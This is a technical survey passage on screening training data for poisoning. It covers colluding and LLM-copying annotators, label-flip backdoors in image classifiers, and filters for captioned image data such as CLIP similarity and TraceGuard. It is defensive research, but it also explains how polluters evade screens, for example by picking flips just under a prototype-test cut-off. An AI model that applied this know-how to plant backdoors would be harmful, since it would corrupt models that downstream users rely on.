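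A developer can look for such pairs by checking whether annotators make the same mistakes more often than their error rates would predict. This requires some items with known answers, or enough honest annotators to show which answers are mistakes. The developer can also assign items at random so that colluders rarely label the same items. If 5% of a large workforce colludes and each item goes to three random people, colluders have a majority on about 0.7% of items.

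It is unclear how often paid annotators deliberately give false labels. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of deliberate lying in any dataset they had collected, though they warn that the model fails when too many annotators are adversarial.

### Annotators who submit a model's answers

Annotators who paste their questions into the same chatbot produce matching answers without contacting each other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. Programs that recognise machine-written prose don't help when the answer is a choice between "toxic" and "harmless".

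Their method uses the developer's own copy of the chatbot's answers. It takes questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer and checks whether two annotators still agree more often on the same question than on different ones:

score = (agreement on the same question) − (agreement on different questions).

If half of the posts that the chatbot called toxic really are toxic, two honest annotators with 80% accuracy will agree on the same post 68% of the time. Their answers to two different posts from this group will match 50% of the time, so each annotator scores 0.18, the difference between the two rates. Someone who copied the chatbot answered "toxic" to all of these posts. That answer matches an honest annotator's half the time, whether or not the two posts are the same, so the copier scores 0.

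The researchers checked the method's assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels and five language models. When the annotator and the developer used the same model, human answers still had more in common with one another than the copied answers did. In simulations with mixed crowds, the method was more robust than the alternatives they tried. They warn that it may fail against people who form their own opinion and then decide how to falsify it, and that catching them may require many questions with known answers.

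It could even favour organised polluters. If a group agrees on random answers unrelated to the chatbot's, its members match each other every time on the same question and half the time on different ones. In the toxic-post example, they would outscore honest annotators once they made up more than about 26% of the crowd.

Developers sometimes cause the problem themselves by showing annotators a model's suggested label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, who often adopted the suggestions and worked no faster. When the researchers graded models against the resulting labels, F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The scores rose because the labels had shifted towards the model's own answers, even though nobody was cheating.

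### Test questions, reputation and the cost of an account

Planting questions with known answers lets the developer judge annotators without relying on other annotators. Raykar and Yu mention that the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower used this method. In the example with two copiers, the copiers would get half of the test questions right and the honest annotators would get 70% right. About 100 questions per person would usually be enough to tell the two groups apart. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate that someone who gets 80 out of 100 right has a true accuracy of roughly 74% to 86%.

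Test questions are much better at catching annotators who guess than those who falsify only a few labels. Someone guessing between two answers has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten questions right, but a polluter who falsifies 1% of their labels would get 20 random test questions right 82% of the time. Test questions work far better when they cover the class whose labels are being falsified. In the FLIP attack, about 26% of truck pictures had false labels, so an annotator who had supplied all the truck labels would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 20 test questions on those pictures. But the developer would have to guess that trucks were the target, and the polluter must not be able to recognise the test questions.

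Reputation systems give more weight to contributors with a good record, but a polluter can earn one by submitting honest work first. *RDPP-TD* (2025) tests this approach in mobile crowdsensing, where people submit readings from their phones. Weighting by reputation resisted collusion better than four other ways of combining the readings, but it did worse when the colluders already had high reputations.

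All of these checks also work less well when a polluter can easily open new accounts. In one of Koutrika and colleagues' simulations, a moderator checked 5% of the items and deleted everything posted by any user who had put a false tag on one of them. This nearly halved the spam in searches that returned random items with the requested tag. A user who puts false tags on ten different items has a 40% chance of being caught this way. If the same user posts each tag from a separate account, each account has only a 5% chance of being caught, and catching it removes only one false tag.

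Benz and colleagues report that captchas at registration did not deter most spammers. IP addresses can help link accounts that belong to one person, though location features alone gave an AUROC of only 0.729 on BibSonomy. The site's operators had those addresses, but developers who download public pictures and tags usually see only user names, so they have little chance of noticing that 50 accounts belong to one polluter.

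## Checking class labels against the examples

A polluter with a new account and an ordinary vocabulary can escape both text filters and contributor scores, but a picture of a truck labelled "deer" still looks different from pictures of deer. Several screens therefore compare each example with others that have the same label. These screens don't require a record of past pollution or a second annotator, but they do require a way to measure how similar two examples are. The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the choice of test that uses it.

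### Tests of a single label

These screens usually compare embeddings rather than pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a picture, and similar pictures have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The neighbour test finds the k pictures most similar to picture i and calculates the share whose labels differ from its own:

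d(i) = (number of the k neighbours with a different label) / k.

Suppose a picture of a truck is falsely labelled "deer", and its 20 nearest neighbours are 18 pictures labelled "truck", one labelled "automobile" and one labelled "deer". Its score is the share of neighbours with a different label, which is 19/20, or 0.95. A natural rule is to flag every picture that scores above 0.5. This test fails wherever false labels outnumber true ones among the neighbours. If 11 of the 20 neighbours are also trucks labelled "deer", the test misses the false label and would flag a correctly labelled truck with the same neighbours.

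Rare examples can fail the neighbour test even when their labels are correct. If a dataset contains only five fire engines, each has at most four others among its 20 neighbours, which leaves at least 16 neighbours of other kinds. If 11 of those are red cars, the test flags the fire engine even though it is correctly labelled "truck".

The prototype test compares each picture with class averages. Let f be the picture's embedding and μ_c the average embedding of all pictures labelled c. The score is

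p = (highest similarity of f to any μ_c) − (similarity of f to the average for its own label).

A picture's score is its similarity to the closest class average minus its similarity to the average of its labelled class. The score is 0 if the labelled class is the closest. A truck labelled "deer" that has a similarity of 0.62 to the truck average and 0.20 to the deer average scores 0.42. False labels distort the averages because the pictures are grouped by the labels being checked. One remedy is to drop the 20% of pictures in each class that are furthest from its average, then recalculate the average.

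This test keeps fire engines, regardless of how many there are, as long as they are closer to the average truck than to the average car. But if a class contains two very different kinds of picture, its average mostly reflects the more common kind, and the rare kind may be closer to another class's average.

A third test uses the training loss, which measures how badly a model's prediction fits the label:

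loss = −ln(probability that the model gives to the label).

The cross-entropy loss on an example is 0.11 if the model gives its label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the loss on falsely labelled examples often stays high for longer. The loss also stays high on rare examples with correct labels, because they are exceptions too.

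Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, allows for a model being surer about some classes than others. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, and get predictions for each part from a model trained on the others, so that no model judges a label it has seen.
2. For each class c, calculate a threshold t_c, the average probability of c among the examples labelled c.
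3. For each example, list the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold.
4. Flag the example if the most probable class on this list is not its label.

If pictures labelled "truck" have an average truck probability of 0.85, the method uses that average as a threshold and flags a picture labelled "deer" with a truck probability of 0.9. Counting the flags for each pair of classes also shows whether errors are mostly in one direction, which is a sign of deliberate pollution. The thresholds protect correct examples in classes that are hard for the model overall, but not rare kinds of pictures in an otherwise easy class.

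### Why the polluted model is a poor judge

In an October 2026 preprint, Dey and Islam repeated the label-only FLIP attack on CIFAR-10 and tried these tests against it. Their two main cases were truck-to-deer and dog-to-cat, each named for the true class followed by the class the trigger should produce. In both, 3% of the training labels were false.

The researchers kept the tests and the false labels the same and changed only the network that supplied the embeddings. One network was the classifier trained on the false labels. Another was DINOv2, a public image encoder trained on unlabeled pictures, which they left unchanged ("frozen"). As a control, they trained the first classifier again on the correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

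On dog-to-cat, the neighbour test's AUROC was 0.546 with the polluted classifier's embeddings, barely better than chance. It was 0.967 with DINOv2 and 0.995 with the control. The table shows average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure gives more weight than AUROC to the most suspicious items. A random ranking would have an average precision of 0.03.

| Source of the embeddings | Neighbours, truck-to-deer | Prototypes, truck-to-deer | Neighbours, dog-to-cat | Prototypes, dog-to-cat |
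|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on false labels | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Classifier trained on correct labels (control) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The polluted classifier does badly because training changes the embeddings until the labels fit. To classify a picture of a dog as "cat", the network has to move the picture's embedding towards those of cats. By the end of training, its nearest neighbours are pictures labelled "cat", so the false label looks right. Jha and colleagues had observed relabelled pictures moving into the target class in this way. DINOv2 was trained without the labels, so they could not affect its embeddings. The control rules out the other explanation, that small classifiers produce poor embeddings for this purpose.

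The polluted classifier's loss separates false labels from correct ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.893 on truck-to-deer and 0.757 on dog-to-cat, but still far too poorly to be useful. Catching 90% of the false labels by loss would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled pictures on truck-to-deer and 29,393 on dog-to-cat. The prototype test with the small DINOv2 would delete 69 and 2,082 to catch the same share. A developer could not set the exact cut-offs behind these counts, because finding them requires knowing which labels are false.

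CIFAR-10 is an easy case for DINOv2, which learned from web pictures of similar subjects. A classifier that uses only a picture's nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or other specialised images, where similar pictures may not lie close together in that space.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, report results that give some reason for caution. They applied SimiFeat, a method based on neighbours' votes, to RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 categories. With 20% of labels replaced at random, it flagged 98.9% of the false labels but also 28.2% of the correct ones. When 40% of labels were false and the errors leaned towards particular classes, it caught only 58.5% of the false labels, probably because many neighbours then shared the same false label. SimiFeat used a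 different network from DINOv2, so these results are only loosely comparable with the DINOv2 results.

### Searching for a planted group

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE take all the examples with one label and look for a minority whose embeddings stand apart from the rest, without checking whether the label fits. The embeddings come from a model trained on the suspect data. This training can move the embeddings of dog images mislabelled as cats close to those of real cats, while still leaving them as a distinct group.

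Activation clustering divides each class into two groups with k-means, a procedure that looks for the division with the smallest total of

‖x − m‖²,

where x is an example's embedding and m is the average of its group. It then flags the smaller group.

Spectral signatures looks for a direction instead of a group. If μ is the class average and v is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, an example's score is

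s(x) = ((x − μ) · v)².

This works if the pollution causes more variation than anything else in the class. Often it doesn't, because pictures also differ in background, lighting and pose. SPECTRE first estimates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the embeddings vary together, using methods that limit the influence of outliers. It then rescales each embedding:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

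After rescaling, clean examples vary about equally in every direction, so any direction with extra variation stands out. SPECTRE gives the highest scores to examples that lie far out in those directions.

All three methods tend to wrongly flag rare examples. If a class contains 4,800 ordinary dogs and 200 hairless ones, the hairless dogs form a small, separate group, even though every label is correct. A frozen encoder does not remove this problem, because the methods don't test whether the hairless dogs look more like another class.

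Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE as a defence against their own attack. Dey and Islam confirmed that it works on truck-to-deer, then measured its drawbacks. They deleted the most suspicious 20% of every class and trained a new classifier on the rest. For the prototype test, they used the small DINOv2. They counted the pictures whose neighbours mostly had different labels, and deleted that many pictures. A developer can find this number without knowing which labels are false. The results are averages of three training runs.

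| Attack and screen | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer, no screen | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck-to-deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck-to-deer, prototypes | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog-to-cat, no screen | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog-to-cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog-to-cat, prototypes | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

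The prototype test did better on both attacks and deleted less than a third as many pictures. On the truck-to-deer attack, it brought accuracy close to the 92.57% of a classifier trained on correct labels. On the dog-to-cat attack, the backdoor still worked about a quarter of the time. Part of that rate is ordinary confusion between dogs and cats, since even a classifier trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

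Activation clustering and spectral signatures, the other two methods that search for a planted group, deleted at least as many correctly labelled pictures as SPECTRE on truck-to-deer. To catch 90% of the false labels, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled pictures, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. On dog-to-cat, SPECTRE and spectral signatures caught less than 90% of the false labels even after deleting half of every class.

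Much of this loss comes from not knowing which class the polluter chose. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, so the defender has to delete from all ten classes to reach the pollution in one. When Dey and Islam ranked all the classes together on dog-to-cat, 2,728 deletions caught only 23% of the false labels. The same number of deletions within the "cat" class would have caught 80%. If the defender knew the target class, SPECTRE could catch 83% while deleting 1,739 clean pictures, which is close to the prototype test's 90% with 2,082 deleted.

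Better embeddings do not help these methods. For activation clustering on dog-to-cat, the AUROC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 with the polluted classifier's embeddings to 0.122 with DINOv2's. This is far below 0.5, which means the method mostly flagged correctly labelled pictures. DINOv2 had not learned from the false labels, so the mislabelled dogs formed no separate group, and the method split the class into two nearly equal clusters.

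How well these filters work also depends heavily on the attack. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that the filters work against many attacks that put a patch on mislabelled pictures, but that many of the older cleaning methods struggle when every picture has its own trigger. Clean-label pollution can also defeat the filters. In the tests Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran for *SAGE*, activation clustering cut one clean-label backdoor's success from 91% to 4% but left another almost unchanged at 89%.

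### High detection scores, unsafe models

Researchers usually compare screens by AUROC, which can rank a worse screen above a better one. Dey and Islam used each of several screens to delete 2,728 pictures from the dog-to-cat data, and retrained the classifier each time. All the screens used DINOv2 embeddings.

| Test | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
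| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The prototype test had the lowest AUROC but left by far the weakest backdoor. AUROC measures how well a screen ranks all 50,000 pictures. The developer deletes only about the top 5% of the list, where the prototype test was much more precise.

Average precision is a better guide, but confident learning left a stronger backdoor than the neighbour test even though their scores were nearly equal. Some false labels probably contribute more to the backdoor than others, so it matters which ones a screen removes as well as how many. The difference of 14 percentage points in backdoor strength is probably too large to be chance, because the prototype test's result varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals between variants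 of the same test, some of which could be chance.

The attacks succeeded at almost the same rates whether or not the prototype test discarded a fifth of each class before recalculating the averages. Without that step, the rates were 0.4% on truck-to-deer and 23.0% on dog-to-cat. False labels also made up roughly a fifth of the target class in both attacks, but this match had little effect on the results.

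The frozen encoder also saves time. Running it on all the pictures took 8% as long as training the classifier once, and computing the prototype scores took less than a tenth of a second. SPECTRE needs a classifier trained on the suspect labels before it can score anything, so the developer has to train twice.

### When the polluter knows the test

Dey and Islam then gave the polluter the encoder and the defender's own scoring program. Among the pictures that would score below a set limit, the polluter chose those whose false labels would most strengthen the backdoor. When he tried to evade the prototype test with dog-to-cat flips, it found 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%.

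That comparison favours the neighbour test, since the polluter was not trying to evade it. But the neighbour test is also harder to evade. Under equally strict limits, the polluter could place 579 flips that passed the prototype test but only five that passed the neighbour test.

A dog picture mislabelled "cat" only has to be about as close to the average cat picture as to the average dog picture to pass the prototype test. The score is continuous, so the polluter can rank candidate pictures precisely and choose those just under the limit. The neighbour test requires the picture to be close to particular pictures already labelled "cat". With 20 neighbours, the score has only 21 possible values, so the polluter has little room to fine-tune his selection.

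For each ordered pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Dey and Islam counted how many pictures from the first class could be relabelled as the second and still have at least half of their neighbours carry that label. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. The count was zero for 29 of the 90 pairs.

A polluter who wants trucks to pass as deer has to use conspicuous label flips. When the researchers required just two of each picture's 20 neighbours to already be labelled "deer", the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. In the dog-to-cat attack, the success rate declined gradually as they tightened the requirement.

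The count predicts little beyond this. In attacks that ignored the screen, the success rate after the prototype test was 0.2% on truck-to-deer, the only pair with a count of zero that the researchers attacked, and about 24% on each of three pairs with counts of 72, 82 and 265. The counts also start from correct labels, so they understate how many examples a polluter could relabel without being caught. Once he has relabelled several similar dogs, they become neighbours with matching labels.

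Switching to a test that the polluter had not prepared for did not help. Dey and Islam used each test separately to delete 5% of the data, then retrained. When the polluter had targeted the prototype test, that test caught 28.4% of the flipped labels and the neighbour test caught 45.0%. The attack still succeeded 24.2% and 22.2% of the time, respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. Deletion with either test lowered the success rate by only four or five percentage points.

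Even so, having to evade the screen greatly weakened the attack. The ordinary dog-to-cat attack succeeded 94.7% of the time without a screen, while the evasive versions succeeded roughly 30% of the time or less, even before any deletion. This polluter chose only which labels to change. A stronger one could also choose the new labels and redesign the rest of the attack around the screen.

### Using a few verified examples

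A developer who has found some of the pollution can use it to look for more. SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues proposed in October 2026, starts with 22 CIFAR-10 pictures that an expert has verified, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two polluted ones. That is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE lets the verified pictures vote, weighted by similarity:

score(x) = Σ g·exp(τ·s) / Σ exp(τ·s).

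Both sums run over the verified pictures, where s is each picture's cosine similarity to x, g is 1 if the picture is polluted and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest pictures dominate. SAGE deletes x if the score is 0.5 or more. Because the sums include 20 clean pictures and only two polluted ones, x has to be distinctly more similar to the polluted pictures than to the clean ones to be deleted. With τ at 13, roughly the value in one of the researchers' tests, the gap in similarity has to be about 0.18.

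The embeddings come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate set of pictures in 100 classes. Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label pollution. In attacks meant to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 polluted pictures on average. It deleted 769 to 995 pictures in all, 35% to 51% of them clean, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. A neighbour test found 19 to 219 of the 500, which is unsurprising when the labels are correct. SAGE was weaker against four clean-label backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time. Without a screen, they worked about 90% of the time or more.

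These results do not carry over to label flips. SAGE's score depends only on the picture, so a picture of a truck gets the same score whether it is labelled "deer" or "truck". If the verified polluted examples were mislabelled trucks, SAGE would tend to delete trucks whatever their labels.

SAGE should delete fewer rare pictures than most tests do. A picture that is equally unlike all 22 verified pictures scores 2/22, or 0.09, and stays in the dataset. SAGE risks deleting clean pictures that resemble the polluted examples and have no clean counterpart among the verified ones. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, compared with 180 to 220.

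The method also depends on the expert being right. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label pollution, but did not test what happens when the expert marks a polluted picture as clean.

### Human review

People spot label flips much more easily, but checking every picture takes too long. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, reduced the work by having people name groups of pictures instead of checking each one. Their method, LABOR, has four steps:

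1. Train a classifier on the suspect labels.
2. Sort the same pictures into as many groups as there are classes, using only their appearance.
3. Have a person look at about 15 random pictures from each group and name it after the majority.
4. Delete every picture for which the classifier's answer differs from the name of its group.

If 80% of the pictures in a group belong to the same class, the most common class among 15 pictures drawn at random will correctly name the group at least 99.6% of the time. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that means inspecting about 150 of the 50,000 pictures.

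Luo and colleagues put a small white square on 1% of the pictures and relabelled them as "airplane". LABOR lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99.67% to 11.70%, while accuracy fell from 93.01% to 92.70%. It deleted 5,253 pictures, although only 500 were polluted, so more than 90% of the deletions were mistakes. On a harder set of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, of which 10,000 pictures were polluted, it deleted 28,579.

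Rare kinds of pictures are especially at risk of deletion because LABOR makes only as many groups as there are classes. An unusual kind of truck has no group of its own. If most examples of it are grouped with the cars, LABOR deletes them together, even though the person who named the group may never have seen one.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LABOR does not work on clean-label pollution. It may also miss some of FLIP's flips, because it checks the classifier's predictions and not the labels. If the classifier has not memorised a false "deer" label and predicts "truck", the prediction agrees with the group and the picture stays. Comparing the group's name directly with the label would avoid this.

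A developer can also have people check what an automatic test flags. On truck-to-deer, the prototype test flags 1,419 pictures at the cut-off that catches 90% of the false labels. Of these, 69 are correctly labelled, and a reviewer could restore them. On dog-to-cat, the reviewer would have to check 3,432 pictures and would restore 2,082. Human review is the most direct protection for rare examples, because a person can recognise an unusual truck as a truck.

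### Language models as label checkers

Models that handle both pictures and text can do a similar job with fewer resources. The simplest approach is to ask such a model what a picture shows and flag the picture if the answer differs from its label. Chen and colleagues tried this with BLIP, an open vision-language model, on the RESISC45 photographs with 20% of labels replaced at random. BLIP flagged 98.9% of the false labels, but also 50.1% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on the remaining photographs was 64.7% accurate, compared with 86.3% for one trained on the full dataset, including the false labels.

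Their own method, MISF, uses language and image models to produce examples of what each class should look like. ChatGPT writes ten descriptions per class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes 50 pictures from each. MISF trains a classifier on these pictures and a small set of verified real ones, then applies it to the suspect data. It accepts a picture if the classifier agrees with the label and is confident, as measured by the Gini impurity of its predicted probabilities:

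G = 1 − Σ p².

Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.42, which is under the limit of 0.5, while probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.62, which is over it. MISF retrains the classifier on the accepted pictures and repeats the process until the classifier's confidence starts to fall for more than half of the pictures accepted earlier. It treats any pictures not accepted by then as faulty.

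In the test where BLIP flagged half of the correct labels, MISF flagged 99.2% of the false labels and 7.1% of the correct ones. Cola, which builds up a trusted set by comparing neighbours, flagged 96.1% of the false labels but only 1.2% of the correct ones. MISF's lead in detecting false labels was larger when the errors were skewed towards particular classes. When 40% of labels were false in this way, MISF flagged 98.4% of them and Cola flagged 54.8%.

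Some of the other comparisons are less convincing. BLIP flagged almost exactly half of the correct labels in every test, on aerial photographs and pictures of pets alike, which suggests a problem in the set-up rather than a general limit of vision-language models. Confident learning did no better than chance, although Dey and Islam found that it did far better on CIFAR-10.

MISF also faces the base-rate problem. In a test on RESISC45 in which 1% of the pictures had backdoor triggers and false labels, it caught 99.8% of those pictures but also flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, so its precision was about 21%. Unusual pictures probably account for a disproportionate share of these false positives, because the generated pictures show what is typical of a class and MISF accepts a picture only if the prediction for it is confident.

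Some researchers ask a language model to correct labels as well as check them. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues did this for motion-sensor readings with labels such as "walking" and "sitting" in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025). They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini to act as an expert, reason step by step and suggest the right label for any reading that looked tampered with, sometimes giving them a few examples first. An earlier version without examples was better at finding false labels than at correcting them. Correcting a label keeps a rare example in the dataset instead of deleting it, but a model that misjudges an unusual way of walking would replace a true label with a false one.

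## Checking captions against images, and replacing them

Class labels come from a short, fixed list, so a screen can compare each picture with others that have the same label. Captions are free text and most are unique, so the usual check compares each picture with its own caption, using a model that has learned which words go with which pictures. Many developers also replace the original captions with ones that a model writes. This removes false captions, but polluters can then target the captioning model.

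### The similarity filter

CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, contains one network for pictures and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that each picture's embedding moved closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To check a new pair, a developer computes the cosine similarity of the picture's embedding u and the caption's embedding v,

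s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and drops the pair if s is below a cut-off.

LAION-400M's developers set the similarity cut-off at 0.3. For LAION-5B, its successor with 5.85 billion pairs, they used 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages. Some developers instead keep a fixed share of the data. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reports that one of the standard filters in DataComp, a public benchmark for methods of selecting training data, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

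These cut-offs are stricter than they look, because even good captions score far below 1. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.31 for machine-written captions of unaltered photographs. A cut-off near 0.3 therefore probably discards many accurate captions along with the false ones.

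Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a cat a similarity of 0.31 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.20 to "a photo of a dog". With a cut-off of 0.28, the filter drops the picture if its caption is "a photo of a dog". A picture of a cat altered with Nightshade keeps the caption "cat", and CLIP still encodes it mostly as a cat, so the pair passes. The alteration targets the part of an image generator that encodes pictures in enough detail to rebuild them. CLIP learned from captions and responds more to a picture's general content, so the alteration affects it much less.

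### Detection tests on Nightshade

*Nightshade* measured this difference using 300 polluted examples for each attacked concept, with each filter set to flag 10% of clean pairs. The similarity filter caught 89% of plain mismatched captions. That would leave about 33 of the 300, far fewer than the 500 or more that this simple attack needed in the earlier experiments. The same filter caught only 47% of the altered pictures, and the remaining 159 were still enough for the attack to work.

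They also tried other ways of detecting or neutralising the altered pictures.

| Defence | Altered pictures caught | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of picture and caption | 47% | under 4% |
| Loss under a clean model | 47% | under 5% |
| Unusual gradients | under 32% | not reported |
| New captions from the BLIP model | none removed | under 6% |

An example's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. The gradient test looked for examples whose gradients differed from the rest. New captions from BLIP barely helped because the attack relies on accurate captions, and BLIP mostly named the same subject as the polluter had.

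Counting how often each concept appears did not work either. When the researchers compared pairs of clean random samples from LAION-5B, each with 500,000 captions, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 polluted pictures changed the frequency of most attacked concepts by less than 30%, so a frequency test sensitive enough to detect the attack would also flag thousands of concepts that had not been attacked.

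The paper reports that the similarity filter had a precision of 91% on mismatched captions and 63% on altered pictures. Combined with the recall and false positive rate above, these figures imply that about half of the first test set and a quarter of the second were polluted. If one pair in a thousand were polluted, precision would be below 1% in both cases.

The attack's developers ran these tests themselves, using general-purpose models available by early 2024. They acknowledged that a similarity model customised to respond to Nightshade's alterations might do better, but they did not build one.

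### Looking for traces across the dataset

A polluter can make each image-caption pair plausible on its own, but the polluted pairs must still teach the model the same thing. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) argues that this common purpose leaves traces across the dataset, such as a repeated phrase or an odd link between two subjects. Its screen uses ordinary CLIP embeddings to look for these traces before any training on the suspect data.

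Suppose a polluter puts a faint trigger on 300 unrelated photographs and works the words "ripe banana" into every caption, so that a model will associate the trigger with bananas. One of the photographs shows a street, and its caption is "a busy street with a ripe banana". TraceGuard calculates six numbers for each pair:

- **Caption support** is the average similarity between this caption and the captions of the ten most similar pictures. Those pictures show streets, and their captions don't mention fruit, so the support is low.
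- **Picture support** is the reverse. It takes the ten most similar captions and averages the similarity between their pictures and this one.
- **The support gap** shows how much similarity drops between the two sides of the pair. If the street picture has an average similarity of 0.85 to its ten neighbours but the captions have only 0.45, the gap is 0.40. TraceGuard also calculates the gap starting from the captions and keeps the larger value.
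- **Neighbour disagreement** compares two routes through the data. One goes to similar pictures and then to pairs with captions like theirs, and the other takes the same steps in reverse order. For an honest pair, both routes tend to end in the same area. For the street picture, one might end among streets and the other among fruit.
- **Phrase frequency** is the share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common phrase.
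- **Erasure gain** is the largest increase in caption support from deleting one phrase. If deleting "with a ripe banana" raises support from 0.45 to 0.80, the gain is 0.35.

In symbols, the caption support of pair i is

S(i) = (1/k) Σ cos(caption i, caption j),

summed over the k pictures j nearest to picture i, with k = 10. The erasure gain is the largest increase in S(i) when TraceGuard recalculates it without one phrase.

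No single measure works against every attack. Li and colleagues set each measure to flag 5% of clean pairs. Neighbour disagreement then caught 90% of the pollution from Shadowcast, an attack that makes a model confuse one subject with another, but only 9% of that from a backdoor with a trigger word. Phrase frequency caught all of the trigger-word pollution but only 2% of Shadowcast's.

TraceGuard therefore sorts the dataset by several combinations of the measures, giving five rankings. It counts how many of the five place a pair in their top 10%. It then picks one ranking and decides how far down the list to go by choosing the share p that maximises

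p · (c − 2),

where c is the average count among the selected pairs minus the average count among the rest. If the top 5% have a c of 3.5, the value is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. If extending the selection to 10% lowers c to 2.5, the value falls to 0.05, so TraceGuard prefers the top 5%.

Finally, it revises the selection. If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, it can instead select all the pairs with that phrase, including those that ranked lower. If the scores drop sharply after a small group at the top, it can select only that group. On an attack called MP-Nav, the revision raised the share of pollution caught from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean pairs removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

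### How well TraceGuard works

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters in 19 attack settings. The settings included attacks on models that match pictures with text, models that answer questions about pictures, and image encoders. VDC, one of the other filters, uses language and vision models to look for contradictions between a picture and its text.

| Filter | Polluted examples removed | Clean examples removed |
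|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Local density | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The average for CLIP similarity doesn't show how much its results varied. It caught more than 93% of the pollution in six settings and at most 26% in each of the other 13. Its result for the BadCLIP attack is uncertain, because it caught 97.7% in this comparison but only 2% in a separate experiment in the same paper.

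When models were trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 settings and at most 10% in 17. Deleting the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Against the backdoor attack BadCLIP++, random deletion left the success rate at 89%, the same as no deletion, while TraceGuard lowered it to 4%.

The share of pollution removed did not reliably predict whether the attack still worked. TraceGuard removed 91% of the pollution from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing all of the pollution lowered the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack. With PoisonedEncoder, the CLIP filter removed only 18% of the pollution, yet the attack stopped working.

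Most of the pairs TraceGuard deleted in the BadCLIP++ test were clean. It removed 5% of the dataset, including all of the polluted pairs and 4.72% of the clean ones. These figures imply that about 0.3% of the pairs were polluted, so it deleted about 16 clean pairs for each polluted one.

Filtering also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, by 19 percentage points for Shadowcast and 14 for MP-Nav. Performance fell at least as much when the researchers deleted only polluted examples, so mistakenly removing clean examples doesn't explain the losses. The polluted examples had apparently taught the model something useful for the test as well as the false association.

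### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard removes data even from clean datasets. It deleted 5% to 10% of those from a single source and 20% of a mixture of four sources. From that mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with alt text, but only 6% of those from one part of COCO, whose captions were written by paid annotators. A developer who merges datasets could therefore lose a large part of one of them. The selection rule contributes to these losses because it deletes the top 1% when no group stands out.

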